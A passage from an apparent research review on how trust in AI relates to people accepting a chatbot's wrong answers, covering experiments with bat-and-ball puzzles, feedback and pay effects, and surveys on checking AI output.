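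The extra recruits may have liked AI more than the surveyed group did, since the researchers didn't match them to the general population. People who come back for a second task may also be more diligent. The survey may have left some of them more alert to AI errors, but this is less likely after a week, particularly for people who had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on the site. The distance from the midpoint is also small enough that chance could account for much of it. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers who recruit online without a survey would normally get people like the extra recruits, so the sceptical half did better than a typical group of such reviewers.

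The setting limits how far the result applies. Participants reviewed ten tables for a small fee and had little to lose if they approved a wrong figure. Beck and colleagues ask whether radiologists who review AI findings, or loan officers who review AI credit recommendations, would behave the same way. Professionals have more knowledge and more at stake, and both could matter more than attitude. They may also review thousands of outputs, and boredom could either make a distrustful person's extra vigilance more noticeable or reduce it.

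No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The thesis and the published article reach the same result with different analyses, but they use the same participants, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would appear again with new people.

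## Trust in AI and accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

The emissions reviewers saw the AI's reading whether they wanted it or not, but people with a chatbot choose whether to ask it anything. Distrust could affect that choice as well as what they do with the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied both steps in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one puzzle. People who reported more trust in AI accepted far more of its wrong answers. The link looks much stronger than the one Beck and colleagues found, but Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the puzzles, so part of the link may come from people reporting more trust because they had accepted the chatbot's answers.

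### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles are of a type Shane Frederick introduced in 2005 in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so:

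*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this kind, adapted from a set that Nave and a colleague had reworded because so many people know the originals. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw points out that a moment's checking shows the tempting answer is wrong. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, unlike the reporting rules in the emissions task.

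Participants with AI had a chatbot (GPT-4o) on the survey page and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents could get the same answer from the chatbot, so following wrong advice doesn't always mean that the chatbot changed the person's mind.

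### How often people followed wrong advice

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 238 had the chatbot and 121 didn't. The people with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. These two figures include puzzles where people never opened the chatbot, so they understate its effect when people did open it. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, reading wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and reading right advice raised it by about 46.

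Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers (77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent without it). Their confidence didn't clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose, which suggests that many people never noticed the errors.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* calls this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded people's answers and measured their scrutiny of the advice only indirectly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gives other reasons someone might accept wrong output. Unmotivated people may barely engage with the task, and novices may have no basis for judging the answer.

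### Trust compared with intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

After the puzzles, participants rated three statements adapted from the Jian trust scale. They also completed a short questionnaire on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, and a two-minute test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. If distrustful people catch more errors, it might be because they are cleverer or more willing to think, rather than because of their distrust.

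Shaw and Nave report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People followed wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time in Study 1, so the odds of following it were 79.8 ÷ 20.2, or about 4 to 1. An odds ratio is the number you multiply the odds by when a trait rises by a set amount, here one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average score).

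The odds ratio for trust was 3.47. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust would have a 93 per cent chance of following wrong advice (odds of about 14 to 1), compared with 53 per cent (about 1.1 to 1) for someone one standard deviation below. The true gap is probably smaller, because ratios from this kind of statistical model exaggerate differences between group averages.

The table gives the ratios for all three traits. A ratio above 1 means people with more of the trait showed the behavior more often, and a ratio below 1 means less often. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

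| | Trust in AI | Fluid intelligence | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: opening the chatbot | 1.64 | 0.70* | 0.65 |
| Study 1: following wrong advice after reading it | 3.47 | 0.23 | 0.74* |
| Study 2: following any advice after reading it | 2.51 | 1.09* | 0.84* |
| All studies: following wrong advice, compared with rejecting it and solving the puzzle | 4.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In Study 1, fluid intelligence mattered at least as much as trust, since a ratio of 0.23 is as strong as one of 4.3 in the opposite direction. Need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether people followed wrong advice once they had read it, although people who scored higher opened the chatbot less and solved more of the puzzles it got wrong.

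Study 2 had 485 participants, 228 of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Trust again predicted following the chatbot, about equally well with and without the time limit. Neither of the other traits did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Study 1 result for intelligence, because the Study 2 analysis combined right and wrong advice. More intelligent participants should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and the two tendencies would cancel out. Trust pushes people towards following both, so it still predicts how often they follow the chatbot overall.

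Shaw and Nave also pooled the trials from all three studies. When people had read wrong advice, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still gave a wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time. All three traits predicted which of the first two outcomes occurred, and trust had the largest ratio. Need for cognition may have been a predictor here partly because there were more data, and partly because the second outcome required people to work out the answer as well as doubt the chatbot.

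Other work reports similar results on need for cognition. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links a low need for cognition to over-reliance, citing a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisers, most of them chatbots, argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Participants with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, though that helps only when the adviser is wrong.

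In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, people who scored higher on a scale of actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) were less accurate at judging AI output (odds ratio 0.72). An employer who replaced a trust questionnaire with one on thinking style might therefore not choose better reviewers.

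### Leaving the chatbot closed or rejecting its answer

People who distrust a chatbot can avoid using it, or use it and reject its answers. Either choice keeps them from following wrong advice, but they can catch an error only if they read the answer.

People who trusted AI less opened the chatbot less often. In Study 1, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of opening it by 1.64. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave found that the 315 people who opened it more than once had an average trust score of 4.44, compared with 3.45 for the 170 who opened it at most once. Fluid intelligence was the same in both groups.

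Less trusting people also rejected more wrong advice after reading it, as the ratios of 3.47 in Study 1 and 4.36 in the pooled data indicate. In the pooled data, accuracy was higher on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right than where it was set to be wrong, and this gap widened with trust (odds ratio 2.81). It narrowed with fluid intelligence (0.69) and slightly with need for cognition (0.83). Because this analysis includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, the 2.81 combines the effects of avoiding the chatbot and rejecting its wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how well distrustful people spot errors.

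People who avoid the chatbot also miss its right answers. In Study 2, without the time limit, people who rarely or never opened it solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles. Frequent users solved 80.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 20.4 per cent when it was set to be wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, frequent users would average about 50 per cent, so avoiding the chatbot would make almost no difference. If it were wrong only one time in ten, they would average 74 per cent. People chose how often to open the chatbot, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but on these figures avoiding it helps only if it is wrong nearly half the time or more. Avoidance isn't an option for the emissions reviewer, whose job is to judge readings already on the screen.

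Rejecting advice after reading it can also lead to mistakes, if distrustful people reject right answers too. The Study 2 result suggests that they do, because trust predicted following advice when right and wrong advice were combined. Shaw and Nave don't report the result separately for right and wrong advice. Their description of Study 1 could also mean that 3.47 is how much more strongly trust predicted following wrong advice than right advice. If so, distrust was associated with better judgement of the answers as well as with more rejection.

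*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) separates right and wrong answers more clearly. It asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three, and participants could look elsewhere before choosing. Participants one standard deviation higher in trust had about 2.0 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer and about 1.7 times the odds of agreeing with a right one. Trust had no clear link with accuracy over all six questions, because the gains on right answers offset the losses on wrong ones. Distrustful participants seem to have had a higher threshold for accepting any answer, since they were more likely to reject both right and wrong ones. The dermatologists described earlier showed a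 similar trade-off.

Doubt about a particular question was more strongly linked to rejecting the chatbot's answer than general distrust was, but it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Yazan and colleagues asked people after each question how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. When the rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about 85% lower if it was wrong and 79% lower if it was right. Less trusting participants opened outside websites more often, but visiting ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy.

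### Trust measured after the puzzles

The trust questions came at the end, so catching the chatbot's errors may have lowered the trust that participants reported. The problem is worse in Study 3, where some participants found out after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The pooled analysis includes these participants.

The size of the link is a reason to suspect something like this. In the emissions experiment, where the attitude questions came a week earlier, the half of reviewers who were more favourable to AI had 1.38 times the other half's odds of missing an error. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Over that distance, Shaw and Nave's odds ratio of 3.47 per standard deviation becomes about 7, and even the lower end of their margin of error (1.79) becomes about 2.5. The tasks and statistical models differ, and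 trust in a system people have just used should predict behaviour better than an attitude to AI in general. Still, the timing of the questions could account for much of the difference between the two results.

The results on opening the chatbot are less affected by this problem. People who leave it closed see none of its errors, so those errors can't have lowered their trust. The ratio for these results is only 1.64, and it could still be biased, since a person who has just ignored a chatbot may say they distrust it to seem consistent.

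The traits in Study 1 were only weakly correlated (between −0.19 and 0.18), which is some evidence against a strong reverse effect, in which catching errors greatly lowers trust. Intelligent participants rejected more wrong advice, so such an effect should have left them clearly less trusting. The weak correlations also make it unlikely that trust is mainly a stand-in for intelligence.

Shaw and Nave's data would allow a more direct test. By chance, some participants saw more wrong answers than others. If errors lower trust, those participants should have reported less trust. The article includes such a test for confidence but not for trust.

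Yazan and colleagues refer to "prior trust in chatbots" in their abstract, but they too asked about it after the task. Their questions concerned chatbots for information search in general, which may have reduced but not removed the influence of the answers people had just seen. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants reported their propensity to trust automation and their need for cognition before the tasks, which is better timing, but they then chose on each item whether to hand it to the AI or answer it themselves. That choice is more like deciding whether to open the chatbot than rejecting an answer after reading it. The emissions experiment therefore remains the better guide to how well an attitude held beforehand predicts missed errors.

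### Pay and feedback compared with trust

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They randomly chose 238 of 450 online participants to earn 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and to learn after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
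| Wrong advice rejected after reading | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected after reading | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on one puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given pay and feedback rejected more than twice as much wrong advice and rejected correct advice less often. They had become better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, whereas the distrustful participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rejected more of both.

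Pay and feedback multiplied the odds of rejecting wrong advice by 4.25, which is similar to the difference associated with one standard deviation of trust in Study 1. The evidence for pay and feedback is stronger, because random assignment makes it clear that they caused the improvement. Trust was not randomly assigned, and some of its apparent effect may come from the late questionnaire. Employers can also offer pay and feedback to every reviewer, whatever their attitude.

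Participants given a bonus and feedback still followed 57.7 per cent of the wrong advice they read. Much of their improvement came from solving puzzles better in general, since their accuracy without the chatbot was 22 points higher than that of participants without the bonus and feedback. They did better than the other group in every condition, but a chatbot set to be wrong lowered their accuracy at least as much, by about 19 points compared with having no chatbot, against 12 points for the other group.

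Study 3 can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people came to rely less on a consistently wrong chatbot only when they received feedback. But Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that pay can help without feedback. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong or decline to answer. In an experiment with 812 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants asked for the AI's advice less often than those without the incentive (4.9 times in six questions, against 5.4) and got more questions right (17 per cent, against 10 per cent).

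Some of that gain could have come from people asking the AI less. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues showed everyone the advice automatically, and the bonuses and penalties still raised accuracy from 7 to 14 per cent. Money therefore also led people to reject wrong answers they had been shown. Even with money at stake, access to the AI lowered accuracy. In the experiment with 812 people, the loss was 16 points with money and 18 without. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, money reduced the loss from 17 points to 11.

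## General attitude or current trust

People may act less on their general attitude to AI than on their *current trust*, the trust they report in a specific system while using it. For example, an emissions reviewer who dislikes AI may still come to rely on a tool that has been right twenty times in a row. This distinction, along with the timing of the questions, could help explain why Shaw and Nave found a much stronger link with missed errors than Beck and colleagues did.

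### Studies that found little or no link

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) write that earlier research found no link between propensity to trust and reliance on AI advice, but neither of the two works they cite supports the claim well.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules. Most participants saw an AI's recommendations, some of which were wrong. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, the researchers compared how often participants followed wrong recommendations with their need for cognition and their "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). None of these is propensity to trust. The researchers report "marginal correlations",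 which suggests a weak link rather than none.

The sample was also too small to settle the question. If the four versions of the task had equal numbers of participants, about 240 people saw recommendations. A sample of that size has an 87 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, but only a 64 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.15, roughly the size found in the emissions experiment.

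According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, a review of research on personality and trust in AI found that agreeable, open and extroverted people often trust AI more, and neurotic people trust it less. They add that the research often measured trust through ratings rather than behaviour, so the review provides little evidence about reliance on AI.

Swaroop and colleagues did find one good predictor of reliance, which was earlier reliance. In both experiments, people who followed more wrong recommendations in the first half of the session also followed more in the second half. People seem to differ consistently in how readily they accept wrong advice, at least over 20 minutes, even if personality questionnaires barely capture the difference. An employer might learn more about this from a short trial with deliberate errors than from asking applicants about themselves.

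A more recent study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a null result for general attitude to AI, although it tested whether people could recognise AI-written text, not whether they could find AI errors. The 254 participants, all Czech speakers, first rated nine statements about AI on a seven-point scale. They then saw pairs of short texts and chose which one a person had written. The researchers expected people with more positive attitudes to do better.

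The study found only weak evidence that general distrust of AI predicts accuracy. The researchers separately analysed a group that received feedback after every pair and a group that received none. In each group, only one of the nine statements predicted accuracy. With feedback, people who preferred not to use AI for important writing did slightly better. This result could easily be due to chance, since about one of the eighteen tests should look significant by chance alone. Without feedback, people who believed that AI writes grammatically correct text did better. That result is much less likely to be due to chance, and it fits the compatibility principle because the belief concerns a specific feature of AI's writing.

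The study doesn't rule out a modest link, however. For the statement that AI poses a risk to human safety, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.90 to 1.14 per point with feedback, and from 0.87 to 1.09 without. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is 1.5 points, these intervals extend as high as about 1.21 and as low as about 0.81 per standard deviation. In the emissions experiment, the odds ratio linking attitude to missed errors is about 1.22 per standard deviation, so an effect of similar size could have gone unnoticed. The analysis also tested all nine statements together, which can hide an effect that several of them share.

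Propensity to trust may affect reliance mainly by raising current trust. In *Impacts of Personal Characteristics on User Trust in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022), a study of 148 people, those with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in a chatbot that made recommendations. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found a similar link after 40 trials with an automated aid. But an indirect effect of this kind is bound to be small. Suppose propensity correlates at 0.40 with current trust, and current trust correlates at 0.24 with following advice, as it did among the dermatologists. If propensity has no other influence, its correlation with following advice will be:

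0.40 × 0.24 ≈ 0.10

Researchers would need nearly 800 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, so failing to detect one in a sample of two or three hundred is weak evidence that propensity to trust doesn't matter.

### Thirty decisions with a trust rating after each

Srinivasan and Thomason measured current trust repeatedly. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. The researchers used each rating to predict what the participant did on the next problem.

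Sixty members of the public answered two-option school science questions, and 20 doctors chose diagnoses for invented patients from a list of four conditions. The AI was simulated, with its mistakes placed at random. For the doctors and 30 members of the public, it was right 71 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The other 30 members of the public had an overconfident version that was right 64 per cent of the time.

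The analysis covers only decisions in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the two agreed, people almost always kept their answer, even if it was wrong. The missed errors are therefore cases where someone switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one, and exclude cases where the person had already given the same wrong answer as the AI.

The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Lower trust went with fewer missed errors but more rejections of correct diagnoses. The doctors were also fairly attached to their first opinions, since they rejected many correct diagnoses even when their trust wasn't low.

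These percentages come from few decisions. Given the accuracy of the doctors and the AI, the doctors probably disagreed at first with about 150 wrong AI diagnoses and about 110 correct ones. If a third of the wrong diagnoses came at moments of high trust, the 18-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true margin is wider, because the same 20 doctors made all the decisions.

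Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each trust rating before correlating trust with how often people switched to the AI's answer. Averaging removes most of the unpredictability of single decisions, so their correlations, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups, look far stronger than any other in this field. The doctors' figures imply a correlation of at most about 0.25 between high trust and accepting a particular wrong diagnosis. That is close to the 0.24 for the dermatologists and somewhat higher than the average of about 0.15 that Patton found for automation.

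Asking people repeatedly about their trust seems to have made little difference to how many errors they missed. People who rated their trust after every science question missed 34.8 per cent of errors, and people who never rated it missed 37.2 per cent.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

The link between trust and switching could arise in two ways. Each doctor may accept more of the AI's diagnoses when their own trust is higher, or some doctors may consistently trust the AI more than others do and accept more of its diagnoses.

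Suppose one doctor rates their trust in the AI 9 after every case and often switches to its diagnosis, while another always rates it 4 and never switches. If a researcher pools their decisions, higher trust will predict switching even though neither doctor's trust ever changed. The rating would then work like a measure of personality, and an employer would learn as much from one questionnaire about this particular AI, given after a few cases, as from thirty ratings.

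Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, so their main analysis mixes the effects of general attitude and current trust. They acknowledge that people who usually have low trust contribute more of the low-trust decisions. They could have separated the two effects by comparing each trust rating with the same person's average. They reanalyzed their later experiments person by person and found a similar overall pattern. But when they looked only at moments of low or high trust, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough decisions to be included.

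Ability could also produce the link. Someone who finds the questions hard and often gets them wrong will see the AI outperform them, so it is reasonable for them to trust it, say that it helps, and switch to its answers more often.

In the later experiments, the trust ratings determined when the AI added an explanation. One of these experiments used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each of two groups. In the adaptive group, the model gave a reason for its answer when trust was below 5 and, where it could, a reason for the other answer when trust was above 8. At high trust, people in this group missed 42.4 per cent of errors, compared with 56.4 per cent in the group without explanations. At low trust, they rejected 44.4 per cent of correct answers, compared with 65.1 per cent. The ratings therefore helped to identify decisions where people needed support. But the benefit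 could have been just as large if the model had identified trusting people at the start and given them reasons for doubt throughout.

### How observed errors change trust and use

If current trust summarises the errors that someone has seen, researchers should be able to estimate it from the AI's record. Srinivasan and Thomason tested several ways of doing this on people whose data they hadn't used to develop the methods. People's trust ratings correlated at 0.35 with the AI's accuracy over its last five answers, and at 0.25 with its accuracy relative to their own. The best method, a statistical model that predicted the change in trust after each problem, reached a correlation of 0.51.

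Even the best method therefore explained only about a quarter of the variation in trust. Some of the rest probably comes from people using the scale differently, since one person's 6 may be another's 8, and some may come from attitudes they already had. Although participants saw the correct answer every time, their ratings only roughly reflected the AI's performance.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that observed errors change behaviour. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with the number of failures randomly set at one, three or five for each person. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Because the number of failures was random, differences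 in personality can't explain the decline.

Participants responded to the tool's record less than it justified. If they had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, they would have valued a turn at 45, 35 or 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents between the best and worst records. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so may partly explain why the difference was smaller.

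Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's opinion of AI's usefulness more than failures on complicated ones did, but their bids to use the tool were almost the same (23 and 25 cents). Bidding to use a tool is also a different task from catching its mistakes.

### A chatbot that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied how people use an adviser's answers once the adviser has a track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and said how confident they were. In one question, participants had to work out when a jar was half full, given that the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, but many people choose day 5.

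Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed their answer.

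The table shows how many people adopted the chatbot's answer in that last conversation. A dash means that the experiment had no such group.

| | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
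| Experiment 4, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |

People relied less on a chatbot with a bad record when they got feedback, but the record made no clear difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, the researchers assigned feedback at random, so the feedback must have caused this change. Pay could have contributed in Shaw and Nave's third study, but it can't have here, because nobody earned anything for a right answer.

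Experiment 3 is also the best test of missed errors. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the chatbot's answer was right about half the time. Nearly everyone in Experiment 2 changed their mind, so the record could make little difference. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who changed their answer gave up a correct one.

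The groups without feedback had about fifty people each, so the difference between 48 and 38 per cent could easily be chance. It doesn't show that a bad record makes a chatbot more persuasive, and the record could still have a modest effect in the expected direction. But the record clearly had a larger effect with feedback than without it.

Among people whose chatbot had been right four times, 67 per cent of those who received feedback accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. People who received feedback had learned, correctly, that the chatbot was reliable, and this made them less likely to notice or act on its mistake.

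Most people also relied heavily on the chatbot from the start. In Experiment 4, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any track record. Human advisers with the same task persuaded 50 per cent. People trusted the chatbot less only after they learned about its mistakes, even though the experiments' instructions had already told them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

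The effect of feedback didn't depend on conversation. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line statement of the supposed correct answer. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the last hint if the source had always been right, and 6 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People seem to have learned how reliable the source was without needing to build a relationship with it.

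### Suspicion without less reliance

People without feedback noticed some of the chatbot's mistakes. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. Yet in the last conversation they were no more resistant to its arguments than people whose chatbot had always been right.

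Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Someone who keeps day 9 as their answer for the sourdough starter knows only that the chatbot disagrees. They don't know that the chatbot made an error unless someone confirms the answer.

Participants' later ratings of the chatbot were more sensitive to its record than their behaviour was. They rated from 1 to 7 how often it had said something wrong and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The second rating measured deceptiveness.

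In Experiment 3, participants who got no feedback thought deliberate deception more likely if the chatbot had always been wrong than if it had always been right, but those with the always-wrong chatbot followed it no less often. In Experiment 2, deceptiveness ratings didn't clearly differ between the three groups. The group whose chatbot had always been right said it had been wrong less often (3.0, compared with 4.0 in each of the other groups), but all three groups followed it about equally often.

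People's ratings did not match their behaviour even when they received feedback. In Experiment 1, people whose chatbot had never been right rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although they had just followed it 61 per cent of the time on the last question.

Several explanations are possible. Participants' suspicions may have been too weak to act on when they faced a fluent argument. The questions may also have created some of the suspicion, since many people might never have considered that the chatbot had instructions to mislead them until a researcher asked. And these are group averages, so the more suspicious people within each group may still have been harder to persuade.

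### Work in which nobody learns the right answer

When people receive feedback, current trust seems to predict behaviour partly because both change when people learn of the AI's errors. Without feedback, current trust can still differ between people and predict what they do, as in Shaw and Nave's first study. But the trust ratings in that study may have reflected people's earlier opinion of AI, how convincing the answers sounded, or a tendency to agree, none of which is evidence of how often the AI was wrong.

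The emissions experiment fits this account, since early errors that nobody pointed out did not make reviewers more careful. General attitude to AI may matter more in such work, because reviewers have little else to base their trust on.

Emissions reviewers can give themselves some feedback by checking the table. Sceptics who check it will find errors that may confirm their scepticism, while trusting reviewers who skip it get no reason to become more careful.

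Reviewers can't rely on their own confidence to make up for missing feedback. In the study by Milička and colleagues, participants without feedback didn't improve over the session. They did worst when they were most confident, scoring below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants with feedback improved, and averaged 65.1 per cent correct against 55.4 per cent for those without it.

An employer could give reviewers feedback by having a second person recheck a sample of the figures and tell the first reviewer the results. If the AI is often wrong, this should make reviewers rely on it less. If it is nearly always right, they will mostly hear that they could have trusted it, and like the people whose chatbot had been right four times, they may then accept its next mistake.

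## Saying that one checks and checking

Distrust can improve someone's checking only if it gets them to check at all. Most people who use AI say they check its output at least sometimes, but browsing records and click counts show that people rarely visit the sources AI cites. The claims and the records come from different people, so they can't show who is exaggerating. In two experiments that recorded both trust and checking, distrustful people checked more. But people also decide whether to check based on how much time they have, what is at stake and whether the answer looks wrong.

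### What people say

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked people to write in their own words whether they check its results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75 per cent described at least some checking, but only 13 per cent said they "always" check.

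Other researchers got quite different figures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 AI users, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and includes questions for employees who use AI at work.

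| Survey | Most frequent checkers | In between | Least frequent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 13% "always" | 62% | 24% rarely or never |
| Warren and colleagues | 1.4% always | 94.7% some of the time | 3.9% never |
| Ryser and colleagues | 38% always | 51% selectively | 11% never |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 56% always or most of the time | 40% sometimes or rarely | 4% never |

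The share of people who say they always check ranges from 1.4 to 38 per cent across surveys, probably in large part because the questions differed. Warren and colleagues listed seven steps, such as looking for more information online, reading the AI's sources or asking a friend, and asked how often people took each one. Almost everyone does at least one of these occasionally, and hardly anyone does them all the time.

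People also mean different things by checking. One person told Kelley and colleagues that they read through the results and look further only "if something seems off". Here, checking means comparing an answer with something else, so reading it through doesn't count. Only a quarter of the 890 responses mentioned comparing the output with other sources, although some people may have done so without mentioning it.

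In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees said they had ever relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 24 per cent who do so rarely and 42 per cent who do so sometimes or more often. Ryser and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that 66 per cent rely on AI output without verifying it, but that figure includes the people who rarely do so. Since 56 per cent said they verify output always or most of the time, at least 22 per cent must be in both groups. Most of them may not have contradicted themselves, because "most of the time" allows for exceptions.

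Staff at Google co-wrote the survey by Kelley and colleagues, staff at Meta co-wrote the one by Warren and colleagues, and the consulting firm KPMG helped fund the one by Gillespie and colleagues. AI companies have some reason to welcome the finding that their users are careful, though the low figures for "always" checking don't make users or companies look good.

### Whether distrustful people report more checking

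Many people who wrote to Kelley and colleagues gave distrust as their reason for checking. Some said they didn't trust AI in general, and others had learned to distrust it after seeing invented references or obvious mistakes. People also gave trust as a reason not to check. One person had checked at first but became "more trusting of its responses" after using AI for longer.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found almost no relationship between how much people trusted a chatbot and whether they said they double-checked it among 153 frequent users, mostly students of computing or engineering. They rated the statements "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it" on a five-point scale. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that they trust the answers, 67 per cent agreed that they double-check, and the correlation between the two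 ratings was 0.01.

Five participants gave the same rating to every statement in the questionnaire. Their scores for trust and checking were therefore identical, which pushed the correlation upwards. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, so more trusting people reported slightly less checking. Pyae still treats this as a null result, since it could be due to chance. But a study of this size would detect a correlation of 0.15 slightly less than half the time, so it can't rule out a link as weak as the one in the emissions experiment.

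Gillespie and colleagues did find that employees who trusted AI more at work reported less critical engagement with it (a coefficient of −0.24, holding other factors constant). Their measure of critical engagement combined five habits, including verifying the accuracy of AI output and considering a tool's limitations. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, had a larger coefficient in the opposite direction (0.41). Employees who had benefited from AI at work also reported more critical engagement (0.21).

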